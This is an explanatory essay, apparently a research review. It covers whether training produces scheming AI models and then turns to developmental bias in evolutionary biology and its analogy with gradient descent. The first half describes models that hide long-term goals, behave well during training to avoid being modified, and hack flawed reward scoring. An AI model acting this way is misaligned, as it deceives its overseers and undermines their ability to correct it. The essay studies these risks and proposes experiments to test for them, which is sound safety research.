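The two arguments are closely related. Suppose a model stores its goal in 40 bits. If the intended goal uses all 40 and a schemer's goal uses only 30, the schemer's other 10 bits can take any value, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to build the schemer for every way to build the well-meaning model. Hubinger described this gap as being some number of bits "underwater". He thought developers might make up 10 bits fairly easily, but that 10,000 could require a fundamentally different kind of training. He did not know which figure was closer to the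 real gap.

Carlsmith (2023), in the report *Scheming AIs*, tried to estimate how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal than an honest model. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer also has to understand honesty in order to imitate it, so it can save only on the pointer that turns a concept into a goal. A model with 2^50 concepts can label each of them with 50 bits, so at one parameter per bit, a simpler pointer saves at most about 50 parameters. Carlsmith concludes that the schemer's simplicity advantage is probably very small.

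Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, 50 in a trillion is negligible. But if each extra bit halves the share of parameter settings that produce a goal, 50 bits make the simpler goal about 10^15 times as common. The bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used allows a penalty this large, but it is only an upper limit, and they tested it on what small networks compute, not on motives.

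Carlsmith points out that if simplicity alone decided which motivations training favours, training should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal, even one that had nothing to do with training, such as maximising hydrogen. He doubts that this would happen. The unintended tendencies found so far, such as running right in CoinRun or giving reckless advice, are closely tied to training data or to characters from pretraining. This is only weak evidence against a pure simplicity bias, because these systems were not shown to be schemers.

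The speed argument, by contrast, holds that a bias towards less computation would favour well-meaning models. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal before it can decide what to do, while a model that already wants the intended result can skip this step. Hubinger doubts that developers could rely on this bias. In translation experiments, the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new text, so forcing a model to compute as little as possible would probably make it less useful.

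One could test the speed argument by training two models that behave alike, one with a hidden long-term goal, and then reducing the amount of reasoning each can do. If the argument is right, the model with the hidden goal should get worse sooner. Hubinger expects a penalty on long reasoning to discourage scheming on easy tasks but not on tasks that need long reasoning anyway.

### If the order of learning matters a lot

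Hubinger considers a scenario in which the outcome of training depends on what the model learns first. At the start, the model has only rough proxies for the intended goal. He asks which route from there improves performance fastest and requires the fewest changes.

A model ends up with the intended goal built in only if it perfects its proxies before it understands its own training. Progress on the proxies slows towards the end, because if a proxy gives the right answer in 99% of cases, only one example in 100 can correct it. By contrast, learning more about the world keeps improving performance on many tasks, so Hubinger expects the model to understand its training long before its proxies are perfect.

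A pointer avoids this problem because the model can use information it already has about what its developers want. But the pointer has to be precise. Hubinger compares a model with such a pointer to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. That is usually its mother, but a duckling raised by people can learn exactly what a mother is and still follow something else. Correcting the pointer takes many small steps, and each helps less than the one before.

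The route to scheming looks shorter, because training only has to extend the model's existing proxy goal from gold coins in this episode to gold coins at any time. The model then has a reason to use everything it knows about what its developers want. Once it does, it performs as well as its knowledge allows, and training puts little pressure on the goal to change.

Developers could speed up the routes to a well-meaning model by looking for examples where the proxy fails. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* describes a model that should pick apples but has learned to take round red things off trees. Training on examples with red ornaments and tomatoes would keep correcting it. But a schemer that knows what an apple is would also get these examples right, so they don't favour the well-meaning model over the schemer.

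Hubinger cites evidence on both sides of whether the path training takes affects the final model. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalised very differently, which suggests that the path matters. But in grokking, a network does poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then settles on an exact algorithm, whatever it did earlier, which suggests that the path matters little. The agreement that Mingard and colleagues found between training and random draws suggests the same. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that the path matters little.

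Later results do not settle the question, but they show that a single answer is unlikely to fit every trait. Some of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code became misaligned with only one of two random seeds. The outcome can therefore vary, but this does not show that the order of learning caused the variation. Researchers could test that more directly by training copies of a model on the same data in different orders. They could also save copies during training and check when the model first understands the intended goal, knows that it is in training, and starts to sacrifice immediate reward for later gains. Evidence that the intended goal regularly guided behaviour before the model understood its training would count strongly against Hubinger's argument.

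### Goals that outlast the episode

Both versions of the argument need the model to care about what happens after the current episode. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which the results of an action can affect the training updates. Training does not reward or punish anything that happens later, so it is not obvious why a model would care about it.

A goal that extends beyond the training episode might develop by itself, since goals do not usually come with a time limit. A model trained to solve maths problems in five minutes may still have the goal of getting a problem solved after the five minutes are up. Before a model has learned that other episodes exist, a goal of getting gold coins in general leads to the same actions as a goal of getting them in the current episode. A model may also measure time in words or simulated steps instead of days, so even a goal with a time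 limit might extend beyond the episode when circumstances change.

Training discourages long-term goals when pursuing them lowers reward. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem scores badly if it spends them writing a letter that urges future generations to solve it. Developers can use this by offering a model fewer coins now in exchange for more in a later episode, and training it to refuse. This works best before the model understands its situation, because a schemer that understands it might refuse the exchange to avoid being changed.

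The other possibility is that training extends the time horizon of the model's goal because scheming would improve its score. Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent could easily do this, since it follows only improvements that very small changes can produce. He offers the analogy that changing a few connections in the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family would not make him devote his life to the distant future.

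The difficulty is easy to see with numbers. Suppose a model values a coin d episodes from now at γ^d, where γ is between 0 and 1. By giving up one coin now, it could protect its goal and collect 1,000 coins after deployment, 10,000 episodes away. This is worthwhile only if

1,000 × γ^10,000 > 1

so γ has to be above about 0.9993. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, or even from 0.9 to 0.999, does not make scheming worthwhile. The gradient therefore gives no push in that direction over most of the range, and a model that trades present coins for later ones may lose reward on the way.

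Carlsmith does not rule this route out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable when a model has billions of parameters. He also describes a mixed case, in which one of a model's many drives happens to favour long-term planning and training gradually strengthens that drive because the planning earns reward. This requires only that such a drive already exists, not a sudden jump.

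Researchers can test whether long-term goals develop by themselves by offering models a trade that training never included, in which they give up reward in the current episode for reward in a later one. They would need to repeat the test at several stages of training, since a refusal is more informative before the model understands why someone might offer the trade. A steady rise in willingness to give up reward now would support Carlsmith's first route. Consistent indifference to later episodes, even as models became better at planning, would count against both routes.

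### Whether counting goals proves anything

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. It cites an experiment by Caballero and colleagues in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of them get other sums wrong. Counting them would lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums, but it did not.

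Training can also reach bad solutions. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on new examples. These networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing would give 50%, while ordinarily trained networks reached 98.5%. The bad networks were often close to the good ones in parameter space, yet ordinary training did not produce them.

Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to assume that every possibility is equally likely unless we know otherwise. A die could come to rest at many angles, but it almost never balances on a corner. Similarly, we can learn little from a list of possible goals until we know how likely training is to produce each one.

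The main reply to the parody is that it counts functions without weighting each one by the number of parameter settings that produce it. That weighting favours simple functions, so it correctly predicts that networks will generalise, but it could still favour schemers. Steven Byrnes argues in a comment on the essay that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same preference, because a shorter description leaves more bits free to vary.

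This answer preserves the form of the argument, but once some goals have far more weight than others, the number of goals no longer decides the outcome. A critic in the same discussion gives the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%. Reaching a conclusion about schemers would require knowing how much of the parameter space leads to each motive, which neither side has measured.

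The critic also mentions CoinRun, where training on a few levels with the coin moved was enough to make agents seek the coin, even though countless strange policies would also have fitted those levels. Byrnes replies that those agents were far too simple to scheme. For a model that can scheme, almost any goal is compatible with perfect behaviour in training, so the success with CoinRun may not carry over to such a model.

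Belrose and Pope go further and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument doesn't justify such a low figure, because a bad argument for scheming is not evidence against it. They also give reasons to think scheming is unlikely. One is spectral bias, the preference for smooth functions, since a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to act. But the models of Dubiński and colleagues misbehaved only when a question contained a small cue, so this preference doesn't always prevent sudden changes, at least when the training data contain examples of bad behaviour.

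Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model stores its goal in a separate place that training could fill with almost anything. They think goals are descriptions of behaviour, and that a network learns many habits that apply in different situations. If so, there may be no list of goals to count. This objection is weaker for a model that makes explicit long-term plans, since its plans show what it is trying to achieve.

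Researchers could test which motives training favours by adapting Soligo and colleagues' comparison of narrow and general solutions. They could train one model to do its tasks as intended and another to do them equally well for the sake of a hidden goal, then compare how far each moved from the pretrained weights, how well each withstood noise, and which motive survived further training. If the hidden goal needed smaller changes and survived better, this would support the argument for scheming. The experiment would still cover only the region around one pretrained model and the goals the researchers chose.

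### What a pretrained model already understands

In Hubinger's account of whether a model learns proxies or knowledge first, the model starts out knowing very little. Developers now start fine-tuning with a model that has already learned a great deal from text. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, written when GPT-4 was the standard example of such a model, Wheaton argues that this changes which is likely to come first.

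A pretrained model already has concepts such as following instructions and respecting ordinary ethical limits. When fine-tuning starts to give it goals, only a small change should be needed to direct it towards one of these concepts. If the model's understanding of ethics is slightly wrong, it will make mistakes, and training will correct them. It can't scheme at this stage, because it doesn't distinguish between its own goal and what its developers want. Scheming becomes possible only if the model first develops a long-term goal that differs from what its developers want, which Wheaton considers unlikely because developers usually begin with short tasks.

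Wheaton adds that a long-term goal and an understanding of training are useful for scheming only together. Let h be the strength of the model's long-term goals and s its understanding of its situation, and suppose the reward from scheming is proportional to h × s. When both are zero, raising either one alone doesn't increase the reward, so the gradient doesn't favour either.

This part of the argument depends on s staying low. Hubinger expected s to rise for other reasons. A model has to know about machine learning to predict text about it, and an agent plans better if it knows what it is. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be investigating their own scorer, so some models can already reason about how they are tested. Once s is above zero, stronger long-term goals could help, although the example with γ suggests that small increases might not be enough.

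The claim about existing concepts has held up better, but it applies to bad motives as well as good ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to draw on a harmful character that the model learned from text, and that text also contains many characters who hide their intentions. The result depends on which concept a given kind of training reaches first. Researchers could find out by rewarding behaviour that an honest assistant and a scheming one would both show, then testing the model where the two would act differently. If Wheaton's argument is right, the honest concept will usually guide behaviour, and more pretraining will make this more likely.

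### The behavioral selection model

Much of this disagreement fits into the behavioral selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The model separates selection from implicit priors, and here the cognitive patterns under selection are motives. A motive's final influence depends on its prior and on how well the resulting behaviour performs in training.

We can put the idea into numbers with the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, which Belrose and Pope describe as a form of Bayesian inference. Applied to motives instead of outputs, it becomes

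influence after training ∝ prior × e^(k × average reward)

where k says how strongly training selects for reward. Suppose k is 100 and three motives each earn an average reward of 0.9, while all other patterns earn 0.7 or less. The priors in the table are invented. The last column shows what happens if the scoring is flawed and a model can earn an extra 0.02 on average by cheating. The model that wants reward cheats, and so does the one that is protecting a long-term goal.

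| Motive | Prior | Influence with equal rewards | Influence with flawed scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task as intended | 6% | 60% | 17% |
| Get as much reward as possible | 3% | 30% | 62% |
| Protect a long-term goal by scoring well | 1% | 10% | 21% |
| All other patterns | 90% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

With equal rewards, the three motives keep their original ratio of 6 to 3 to 1. Training removes everything that scored badly, so scheming becomes ten times as influential as it was, even though it never earned more reward than the intended motive. The counting, simplicity and speed arguments, and Wheaton's argument about existing concepts, are all about the prior column.

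The last column shows that a small difference in reward can overturn a prior. A difference of 0.02 multiplies the ratio between two motives by about 7.4. The same formula gives the reward difference needed to make up Hubinger's missing bits. With k at 100, cancelling a disadvantage of 10 bits takes a difference of about 0.07. Cancelling 10,000 bits would take a difference of about 69, which is impossible if rewards range from 0 to 1. Developers can create a reward difference only where the motives lead to different behaviour during training, which a successful schemer avoids.

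Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly. Under plain policy-gradient updates, a common behaviour can grow faster than a rarer one that earns the same reward, so the ratio between motives might not stay fixed either. Motives in one network also share parameters and may combine. Hubinger expects a mixture like that in people, who follow some of their drives and work around others.

Researchers could estimate the priors by training many copies of a model with a reward that suits all three motives equally, then testing each copy in situations where the motives would lead to different actions. Removing a familiar shortcut would test for reward-seeking, and offering a later benefit in exchange for a lower present score would test for a long-term goal. The share of copies that followed each motive would give a rough estimate of the middle column.

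The reward-hacking experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic comes closer to the last column. After learning to cheat, their model described reward as its real goal, as the framework predicts when flawed scoring favours a reward-seeking motive. This is weak evidence about the size of the prior, because training itself rewarded cheating and a model's description of its goal may not match what guides its behaviour.

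## What biology says about stable processes and exploratory variation

Natural selection can act only on variants that arise, much as reinforcement learning can reward only outputs that a model produces. Mutations change an organism's genotype, its inherited genetic sequence, while selection acts on its phenotype, which is its form, physiology and behaviour. Mutations occur regardless of what the organism needs, but the way it develops makes some changes of form easy for them to produce and others very hard. Biologists call this unevenness developmental bias.

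### Old machinery under new control

The theory of facilitated variation tries to explain how random mutations produce so many workable new forms. According to *The Theory of Facilitated Variation* (Gerhart and Kirschner, 2007), animals have used mostly the same cellular machinery since the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. Evolution has mainly changed the machinery's regulation, meaning when, where and how much each part operates.

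Gerhart and Kirschner call this machinery the conserved core processes. They date the copying of DNA to about three billion years ago, the internal skeleton of cells to two billion, and many of the signals between cells to one billion. About 79% of mouse genes have sequences older than the Cambrian, and the protein actin is 91% identical in yeast and humans. Most mutations that alter such proteins are harmful, so selection removes them. Gerhart and Kirschner argue that the core processes have properties that make everything else easier to change.

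One of these properties is weak regulatory linkage, in which a signal triggers a complex response without specifying it. The process can already produce the whole response but blocks itself, and the signal only lifts the block. In a vertebrate embryo, for example, a small group of cells called the organizer causes nearby cells to form the nervous system. The nearby cells inhibit themselves from doing this with a signal, and the organizer releases proteins that interfere with that signal. Biologists once assumed that the organizer sent detailed instructions.

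Because the trigger carries so little information, evolution can easily replace it with another. Temperature or crowding determines sex in some fish and reptiles, and chromosomes determine it in others, although the underlying mechanisms are similar in all vertebrates.

### How exploratory processes work

Other core processes generate a large number of states and stabilise the few that work. Microtubules, the stiff filaments that help give a cell its structure, are an example:

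1. Many microtubules grow outward from a central point in random directions.
2. Each is unstable and soon shrinks back, unless something stops it.
3. If a microtubule happens to touch a stabilising molecule at the cell's edge, the molecule traps its tip and the whole filament stays.
4. The others keep growing and shrinking, so more and more of them end up attached where the stabilising molecules are.

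If these molecules cover 5% of the cell's edge, one round of growth has a 5% chance of reaching them, 14 rounds have a 51% chance, and 60 have a 95% chance. If a mutation moves the molecules to the other side of the cell, the chances stay the same and the microtubules gather there instead. Most of the growth is wasted, but the same process can build many different structures.

Nerves and blood vessels find their targets in a similar way, so they can adjust when a limb changes shape. Suppose a mutation lengthens the bones of a forelimb, as happened when bats evolved wings. The embryonic limb at first contains only the cells that will form bone and the inner layer of skin. Muscle cells move in and take up positions according to signals from those tissues. More nerve fibres than necessary then grow out from the spinal cord. Those that reach a muscle receive a protein that keeps them in place,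 and the rest shrink back. Cells short of oxygen release signals that make nearby blood vessels grow towards them. The longer bones therefore get muscles, nerves and a blood supply without further mutations.

If each of these four tissues needed its own mutation, and each mutation occurred in one birth in 100,000, only one birth in 10^20 would have all four. The mutations could also accumulate one at a time through selection, but only if the intermediate forms did at least as well as the original.

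The best experimental support comes from the beaks of Galápagos finches. Abzhanov and colleagues compared a species with a large, nutcracker-like beak to one with a small, pointed beak. The large-beaked species produced more of the signalling protein Bmp in the developing beak, and produced it earlier. When the researchers added Bmp to chicken embryos, the chicks grew deep, broad beaks whose parts fitted together and joined the head properly. Raising the level of another protein, calmodulin, made the beaks longer. These experiments show that one small change in regulation can alter many parts in a coordinated way, though they don't show which mutations the finches' ancestors had.

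Gerhart and Kirschner themselves raise the problem that their theory can explain almost anything after the event, and they accept any kind of regulatory change as consistent with it. In response, they predict that regulatory changes will predominate as biologists work out the history of new traits, and that introducing small regulatory changes in experiments will produce large but viable changes in the organism. A new trait that required many new proteins and a separate mutation for each affected part would be evidence against the theory. They concede that some important proteins evolved later, including those of hair, bone and the vertebrate immune system.

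### Traits that evolve together

Biologists can measure one form of bias without knowing how an organism develops. The same gene often affects several traits, so selection on one trait can change the others too. The G-matrix is a table of how much each heritable trait varies in a population (its variance) and how far each pair of traits varies together (their covariance). Russell Lande's version of the breeder's equation uses it to predict how average traits will change in one generation:

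change in traits = G × β

Here β lists the strength of selection on each trait. Take two traits that each have a variance of 1 and have a covariance of 0.8. The equation becomes

change in first trait = β1 + 0.8 × β2

change in second trait = 0.8 × β1 + β2

| Selection on first trait | Selection on second trait | Change in first trait | Change in second trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
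| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2.78 | −2.22 | 1 | 0 |

Selection on the first trait alone changes it by 1 and the second by 0.8. The population evolves nine times as far when selection pushes both traits up as when it pushes one up and the other down. Selection can change only the first trait, but this requires strong selection against the second.

Measurements partly support the equation. Czesak, Fox and Wolf (2006), in *Experimental Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity*, note that genetic correlations often, but not always, predict how selection on one trait will affect another. *Conserved wing shape variation across biological scales unveils dialectical relationships* compares the genetic variation in wing shape with how far populations have diverged. Divergence grew roughly as the 0.8th power of genetic variance, so wing features with twice the variance had diverged about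 1.7 times as much. Theory predicts a power of 1 if random drift is the main cause, and that is within the study's margin of error. The result therefore shows that populations diverge mostly in the directions in which they vary, but not that this bias in variation changed what selection achieved.

Over longer periods, selection can overcome such correlations or change them. *Detecting natural selection in trait-trait coevolution* found many pairs of traits in yeast and flies whose correlation across lineages differed significantly from the correlation that mutations produce. The G-matrix can also change quickly. In simulations by Draghi and Whitlock (2012), genetic correlations shifted rapidly as simple developmental networks evolved. Lande's equation is therefore most reliable over a few generations, before G has changed much.

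### Why evolution finds some shapes first

Bias can also arise because some phenotypes have many more genotypes than others. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* gives an example from the genetic code, in which three DNA letters specify one amino acid, a building block of proteins. ATG specifies methionine. One single-letter change makes it specify valine, two make it specify leucine, and three make it specify isoleucine. If every change is equally likely, isoleucine will appear three times as often as valine, regardless of which is more useful.

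The differences are far larger in RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical letter that folds up on itself. The roughly 1.1 trillion possible chains of 20 letters fold into only 11,219 shapes. That averages about 98 million chains per shape, but a small fraction of the shapes account for most of the chains. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports a bias towards simple forms in RNA, protein complexes and a model of yeast gene regulation, consistent with the bound that links probability to simplicity.

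Many mutations change an RNA molecule's sequence without changing its shape. Sequences that share a shape and are linked by such mutations form a neutral network. A population can drift across this network without any change in fitness. As it drifts, it comes within one mutation of new shapes, so mutations with no immediate effect can determine what evolves later.

In *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) worked out how long a population takes to discover a new shape. For a population spread over many sequences, the median time is

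generations ≈ 0.69 / (M × φ)

where M is the number of new mutations per generation and φ is the share of mutations from the current neutral network that lead to the new shape. If M is 10, a shape reached by one mutation in 100 takes about 7 generations to appear. A shape reached by one in a million takes about 69,000. Less diverse populations search more slowly, but the time is still inversely proportional to φ.

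Simulations with 20-letter RNA broadly confirmed this. Populations found the most accessible shapes in about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, they still had not found more than 42% of the shapes one mutation away from their neutral network. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take over ten trillion generations.

They then tested whether a common shape could take over a population when a rarer shape was fitter. They simulated 1,000 individuals with 12-letter RNA sequences, starting from a shape that was less fit than two alternatives. About 6.7% of mutations led to one alternative and 0.15% to the other. No single mutation turned one alternative into the other, so a population that settled on one could not easily switch. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter, because it appeared earlier and more often.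 At higher mutation rates, populations found the rare shape more often, but it was also more fragile, so descendants lost it more easily.

Populations can still reach the fittest form despite this bias. In simulations from *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, which assigned fitness values to shapes at random, more than 80% of populations using natural RNA's pairing rules reached the highest fitness available. Schaper and Louis instead asked which of two particular shapes would take over first.

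Natural RNAs also show signs of this bias. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* describes work by Dingle and colleagues, who generated random RNA sequences of 126 letters. The shapes these sequences fold into closely resembled those of natural RNAs that do not code for proteins, for example in their number of paired stems. Selection may still have favoured some shapes over others, but it seems to have acted mainly on the kinds that random sequences commonly produce.

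### Evolving under changing goals

A bias helps if the variants it makes common are useful. In *Facilitated Variation* (2008), Parter, Kashtan and Alon asked whether a population's history could make its mutations more useful. They simulated the evolution of small electronic circuits and RNA molecules under fixed and changing goals.

The circuits had four inputs and up to 12 logic gates, with the wiring encoded in a string of 104 bits. A population of 5,000 evolved for 100,000 generations. One goal was to output "yes" if the first two inputs differed or the last two differed. This goal never changed in the fixed condition, but in the changing condition it switched every 20 generations to a related goal, such as outputting "yes" if the first two inputs matched or the last two differed. All the goals combined the same kinds of subgoal. The RNA populations evolved towards a cloverleaf shape,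 and in the changing condition the goal sometimes switched to a version with one of the folded loops open.

Populations that evolved under changing goals came to adapt to each switch quickly, often within one generation and with only one or two mutations. Populations that evolved under a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to meet a new goal and needed about five times as many mutations. In the changing-goal populations, a few positions in the genome had become triggers that could switch a whole module from one state to another. The fixed-goal populations settled near the centre of their neutral network, where mutations had little effect, while the changing-goal populations settled at the edge, close to the solutions for earlier goals.

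The researchers then tested goals that neither population had faced, starting each contest with equal numbers from each. When the new goal combined familiar subgoals in a new way, descendants of the changing-goal populations took over in about 75% of the circuit runs and 68% of the RNA runs. When one subgoal was new, they took over in about 70% of the circuit runs, but the RNA runs showed no clear difference. The changing-goal populations had no advantage on random goals, so they had become better at varying in particular directions rather than at adapting in general.

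These results support part of the theory of facilitated variation. In the circuits, mutations came to have a larger effect on their own module and a smaller effect on the others. In the theory, core processes also increase the genetic variation a population can carry, but here the changing-goal populations had less of it. The more adaptable circuits also usually used more gates than necessary. Once the goal stopped changing, their useful variation declined within a few tens of generations if there was even slight selection for smaller circuits.

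Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, studied how development changes the variation available to selection. Their model is a network of genes that switch one another on and off as an embryo develops. According to *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017), their main finding was that such a network can come to store several body forms that selection favoured in the past and produce them again from random starting conditions. This happens because selection strengthens links between genes whose activity it repeatedly favours together.

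Kouvaris and colleagues tested whether these networks could also produce useful forms that selection had never favoured. They defined a family of eight insect-like forms built from the same set of modules and used only three of them as targets. The results depended on how long each target lasted:

- When the target changed every 2 generations, the network settled on one compromise form that matched none of the three.
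- When it changed every 4 million generations, the network produced only the first target.
- When it changed every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three targets and occasionally other members of the family.

At a similar intermediate rate, performance on unseen members of the family improved at first, then declined as the network specialised in its past targets. Random noise in the targets delayed this decline. A penalty that favoured having few links between genes worked best. The network then produced all eight forms, although too strong a penalty stopped it from learning anything. A few links were enough because the genes within each module had to change together but the modules could vary independently.

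### Whether selection favours the capacity to evolve

Evolvability is the capacity to produce heritable variation that helps in new conditions. The simulations show that it can evolve, but biologists disagree about whether selection favours it, because selection can't act on a benefit that has not yet occurred. Kouvaris and colleagues note that when selection can influence how much a population varies, it nearly always reduces the variation, since offspring that differ from a well-adapted parent usually do worse.

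An individual also has only one genotype, so selection does not act directly on the range of forms that its possible mutations would produce. *Development and selective grain make plasticity 'take the lead' in adaptive evolution* argues that selection on this range would therefore ordinarily have to act on whole lineages over many generations. A lineage whose mutations were more often useful would have to last long enough to outcompete the others, even if its members had no advantage at first. The rapid loss of useful variation in the circuits suggests that this would be difficult in a stable environment.

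Others reply that a change in development can help organisms immediately and also improve future variation. Suppose conditions favour long front and back legs in some periods and short ones in others. A mutation that makes both pairs grow together helps its carriers match either condition, and also makes later mutations more likely to change both pairs at once. *Evolutionary Connectionism* cites an analysis by Pavlicev and colleagues in which selection favoured gene variants that correlated two traits in this way. In simulations reported in *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity*, the effects of mutations on two traits became correlated when the best values of those traits changed together, but not when they changed independently.

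Kouvaris and colleagues also built their model so that competition between lineages could not explain the result. Each mutation replaced the existing version if it improved fitness under current conditions and disappeared otherwise, always before the next mutation arose. The networks still became better at producing new members of the family. Selection for immediate benefits can therefore be enough to produce this ability, at least when future conditions have the same structure as past ones.

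Gerhart and Kirschner think exploratory growth and weak linkage spread because they helped individual animals cope with injury, developmental errors and changing surroundings. These traits also made it easier for animals to evolve new forms, but as a by-product, so Gerhart and Kirschner too see no need for selection for future benefits. This would explain why the capacity to evolve new forms can last through long stable periods, when it brings no advantage itself.

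Flexibility within a lifetime does not necessarily speed up evolution. Draghi and Whitlock evolved populations that adjusted their development to their surroundings. These populations had more genetic variation than populations from a constant environment, and their traits were more strongly correlated when the best values for those traits varied together, but they did not respond much faster to selection.

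Evidence from living species is harder to interpret. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* describes several species of *Pheidole* ants that do not normally produce a very large "supersoldier" caste but can do so when researchers induce it in the laboratory. This suggests that they have kept the ability for 45 to 60 million years without using it, far longer than the circuits kept theirs. The same genes may also help to build ordinary soldiers, so selection may have preserved the ability for that reason rather than for future use. Parter and colleagues propose a more direct test that compares organisms that evolved in varying environments with those that evolved in constant ones. If they are right, organisms from constant environments should have lost much of their capacity to vary in useful ways.

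## How far the comparison with evolution holds

Organisms and pretrained networks both change more easily in some ways than in others. Some AI researchers think the two are similar enough in this respect for biology to help predict what training will do. An older comparison is about goals. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet people use contraception, so a model might likewise end up with goals other than those its training rewarded. The newer comparison is about variation, specifically whether evolution and training make the same kinds of change easy for the same reasons.

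### A shared equation

In Lande's equation, selection pressures pass through the G-matrix to produce changes in traits. A small training step has the same form if we replace the G-matrix with a table of how far the gradients of different behaviours overlap. In the example of formal writing and cautious advice, each behaviour's overlap with itself was 1 and the overlap between them was 0.6. If training pushes on formal writing with strength p1 and on cautious advice with strength p2, then for each unit of step size,

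improvement in formal writing = p1 + 0.6 × p2

improvement in cautious advice = 0.6 × p1 + p2

These are also the equations for two traits that each have a variance of 1 and have a covariance of 0.6.

The table of overlaps is a G-matrix if all the weights vary independently and with the same variance. Suppose we copy a network many times and add a small random change, with variance v, to each weight in each copy. The covariance between two behaviours across the copies is then v times the overlap of their gradients. In a living population, G also depends on past selection, on mating and on which mutations are common.

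Similar equations are weak evidence of a deeper similarity, because almost any smooth process looks linear over a small enough step. Defenders of the comparison accept this and put more weight on phenomena that appear in both evolution and gradient-based training.

| Claim | In organisms | In networks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few directions of change dominate | A few combinations of traits often account for most of the variation in G | Fine-tuning can work with a few hundred adjustable numbers | Measured in both, but in different ways |
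| Most small changes do almost nothing | Many mutations leave an RNA molecule's shape as it was | The loss is nearly flat in most directions | Measured in both |
| A varied history makes useful changes easier | Simulated circuits adapt faster after changing goals | Pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension of new tasks | Measured, but the causes may differ |
| Correlated traits explain emergent misalignment | Selection on one trait also shifts others | Gradients for different behaviours overlap | Conjecture |

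G only loosely resembles the low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning. A population that varies mostly in a few combinations of traits will be slow to evolve other combinations. A low intrinsic dimension means that even a small random set of directions contains a good solution. The task therefore constrains the weights in few ways, but this does not show that other behaviours would be hard to learn.

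The explanation of emergent misalignment has only indirect support. Nadaf found the proposed overlap for insecure code, but a larger one for ordinary chat. A better test would measure the overlaps among many behaviours before any harmful training, use them to predict which behaviours will change, and then do the training.

### How selection might favour flexibility

Defenders of the comparison reply to the objection that selection can't act on future benefits by arguing that it is also too imprecise to remove every trait that is slightly harmful now. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, an essay on natural selection and information theory, describes each generation as a random sample from the mix of gene variants that selection would ideally produce. Selection can reliably favour a mutation only when Ne × s is well above 1, where Ne is the effective size of the population and s is the mutation's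 fitness advantage. In an effective population of 10,000, chance outweighs advantages much smaller than 0.01%.

Suppose an environment switches between two states every 1,000 generations, and being poorly adapted lowers fitness by 2%. A flexible lineage that readapts 50 generations sooner than its rivals has an average advantage of

0.02 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Suppose its flexibility also costs it 0.005% of its fitness in every generation. In a population of 10,000, the cost is half the 0.01% threshold and the benefit is ten times the threshold. Selection could therefore favour flexibility without any foresight. The population would have to be larger than about 1,000, or chance would swamp the benefit too, and smaller than about 20,000, or selection would notice the cost. This is a rough argument, because the benefit arrives only after each switch and the flexible lineage could disappear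 while it waits.

The argument may also explain how conserved cores begin, though this is conjecture even for cells. Selection can't tune a chemical pathway whose effect on fitness is below the threshold. If the pathway feeds into a central process that affects much of the cell, it becomes less independent, but its effect may rise above the threshold, making it easier for selection to tune.

Training on random batches has a similar limit, since noise hides very small differences in loss. Defenders of the comparison expect both evolution and training to drift in directions that barely affect fitness or loss, and to spend more time in flat regions, where more such directions exist. They also suspect that very large networks learn well partly because their many spare parameters make the search easier. *Selection As Noisy Channel* says its author is still working out how selection corresponds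 to gradient descent.

### A population or a single model

Some effects of evolution depend on having many lineages. A lineage that multiplies tenfold in 99% of generations but dies out in the other 1% grows far faster on average than one that grows by 10% in every generation. However, its chance of surviving 500 generations is under 1%, so the steady lineage will probably be the one that remains, provided the faster one has not crowded it out first. Long-term success can therefore shape a population without any foresight.

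A training run has only one set of weights at a time. If its updates lead to poor weights, no competing lineage can replace them unless the developers train several copies and keep the best.

People disagree about whether gradient descent counts as selection. *Optimisation*, an essay on the difference between selecting and predicting, treats it as selection. One commenter objects that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and neither accepts nor rejects anything. Another replies that gradient descent in effect compares all possible small steps and takes the one that lowers the loss fastest.

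A small example supports the reply. Suppose half of a population has a weight of −0.1, the other half has a weight of 0.1, and fitness is 1 + 0.5 × weight. Their fitnesses are 0.95 and 1.05, so after one generation the average weight moves from 0 to 0.005, which is the variance of the weight (0.01) times the slope of fitness (0.5). A gradient step with a step size of 0.01 would move a single network's weight by the same amount.

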